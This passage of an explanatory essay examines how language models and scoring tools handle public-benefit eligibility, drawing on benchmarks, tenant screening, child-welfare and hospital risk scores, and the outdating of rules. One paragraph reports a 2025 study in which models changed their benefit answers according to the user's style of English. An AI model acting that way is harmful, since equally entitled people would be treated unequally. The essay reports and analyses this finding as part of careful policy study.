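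Some rules are now easy for leading models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of rules with nested exceptions, includes two requirements for British citizenship. Every leading model tested got all of these cases right, while the small GPT-5-nano got 48.8 percent right on the language requirement. The study focuses on longer chains of exceptions, which leading models can still get wrong.

A user's wording can also affect a model's answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 50 American benefits, each with one eligible and one ineligible applicant. The models were given every fact needed for the decision, but their answers still varied with the way the user wrote. An agency that used such a model could treat two equally entitled people differently because of their style of English.

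The most informative recent test is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which has 459 scenarios about food stamps and scoring guides that policy experts checked. As of 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93 percent. An earlier part of the study, from June, varied the help that models had. These are the average scores:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One answer only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
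| Conversation with the user | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Searching the web, which helps a model find the rule, raised scores by about 5 points. Asking the user questions, which helps it find out whether the rule applies, raised them by about 25. Some of that larger gain may come from longer exchanges covering more of the items in the scoring guide. Still, Vals AI's experts recognised the pattern from their own field, where a thorough interview is the best-known way to avoid mistakes in food-stamp cases.

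A current model can probably explain how a voucher works, but it can't tell whether Mary Louis has one unless somebody asks her. DAPLab's test addresses this by hiding some of the taxpayer's circumstances to see whether the model asks about them.

In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for staff at a mental-health organisation, a language model picks out facts such as age, monthly income and savings from what staff enter about a client. Formulas that people wrote from government websites then check eligibility. The developers chose this design because the model on its own could give outdated or incorrect answers. A lawyer can also check the formulas step by step against the statute, but if the language model misreads a fact, the result will still be wrong.

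### Leaving the decision to a person

SafeRent's settlement largely stopped scores for voucher holders. Withholding a score requires the company to know who holds a voucher, but unlike adding voucher status to the model's data, it doesn't require payment histories from hundreds of past holders. It is therefore the natural choice for a new or rare benefit, where such histories may not exist for years.

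Whether declining to score helps depends on the person who decides instead. A landlord who receives only the underlying records may reject a voucher holder because of the old debts that lowered the score. If reviews take a week, the apartment may go to someone with an instant approval. Referral also fails if applicants must volunteer a fact that nobody asks for.

There is some evidence that reviewers can catch wrong scores. For a time, a software fault caused Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so it showed staff incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had other information, including what the caller had told them.

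The hospital program that predicted costs is less encouraging, because doctors' judgement hardly changed the share of Black patients among those who received extra help. A doctor can easily notice that one patient is sicker than the score suggests, but because each doctor sees only a few cases, it is much harder to notice that scores are too low for a whole group.

Much depends on whether a landlord will reconsider a decision. Of the two SafeRent landlords, Metropolitan accepted no appeals, while Corcoran eventually reversed its decision. Neither the Allegheny study nor the hospital study tested reviewers on cases where a benefit was missing from the data, so nobody knows how often reviewers would correct that kind of error.

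A reviewer who sees only the same columns as the model cannot correct an omission, and may well defer to the score for lack of anything better. The reviewer needs to see the missing fact, understand what it changes and have the authority to act on it. Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement would probably also help. An agency can check whether referral is working by recording how often reviewers depart from the score for people with the benefit, and how those cases turn out.

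### When the rules change after training

A correct repair can go out of date when the rules change. In 2013 Britain introduced a tax charge that takes back some or all Child Benefit from families with a high earner. Until then, having children had predicted receipt of the benefit very well. Popova and colleagues found that take-up among the highest-income quarter of eligible families fell by more than 10 percentage points that year. A model that was trained on 2012 records and used the presence of children as a stand-in for the benefit would have continued to count these families as recipients.

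Take-up kept falling after 2013, and by 2023 it was about 15 points below its 2008 level. Changes in the kinds of families who were eligible explain less than 4 points of that fall. Most of it was a conditional shift, meaning that families with the same recorded characteristics became less likely to claim.

Calculators are easier to update than learned models, because somebody can change the formula on the day the law changes. But the formula only determines who is entitled to a benefit, and whether they claim it depends on how they respond to the change. For the most recent year, EUROMOD has no official statistics to match its results to, so it applies the previous year's adjustment to the newly eligible population. That is a reasonable stopgap for most reforms, but applied to the 2013 charge, it would have overstated how many high earners still claimed.

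Language models can also be out of date on the rules. In Vals AI's test, they did worse on questions about recent changes to food stamps, such as new limits on immigrants' eligibility. They did better on new exceptions to the work requirements, perhaps because people had written much more about those.

A learned model takes longest to correct. If it predicts whether a tenant will miss rent within a year, and a voucher rule changes in January, there are no complete outcomes under the new rule until the following January, and the landlord then needs outcomes for a few hundred voucher holders. The developer can shorten the delay by making someone responsible for watching the rules in the inventory. When a rule changes, a calculator can apply the old and new versions to the same households to show whose entitlement has changed. The company can then withhold scores only for those people until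 it has seen how they fare under the new rule.
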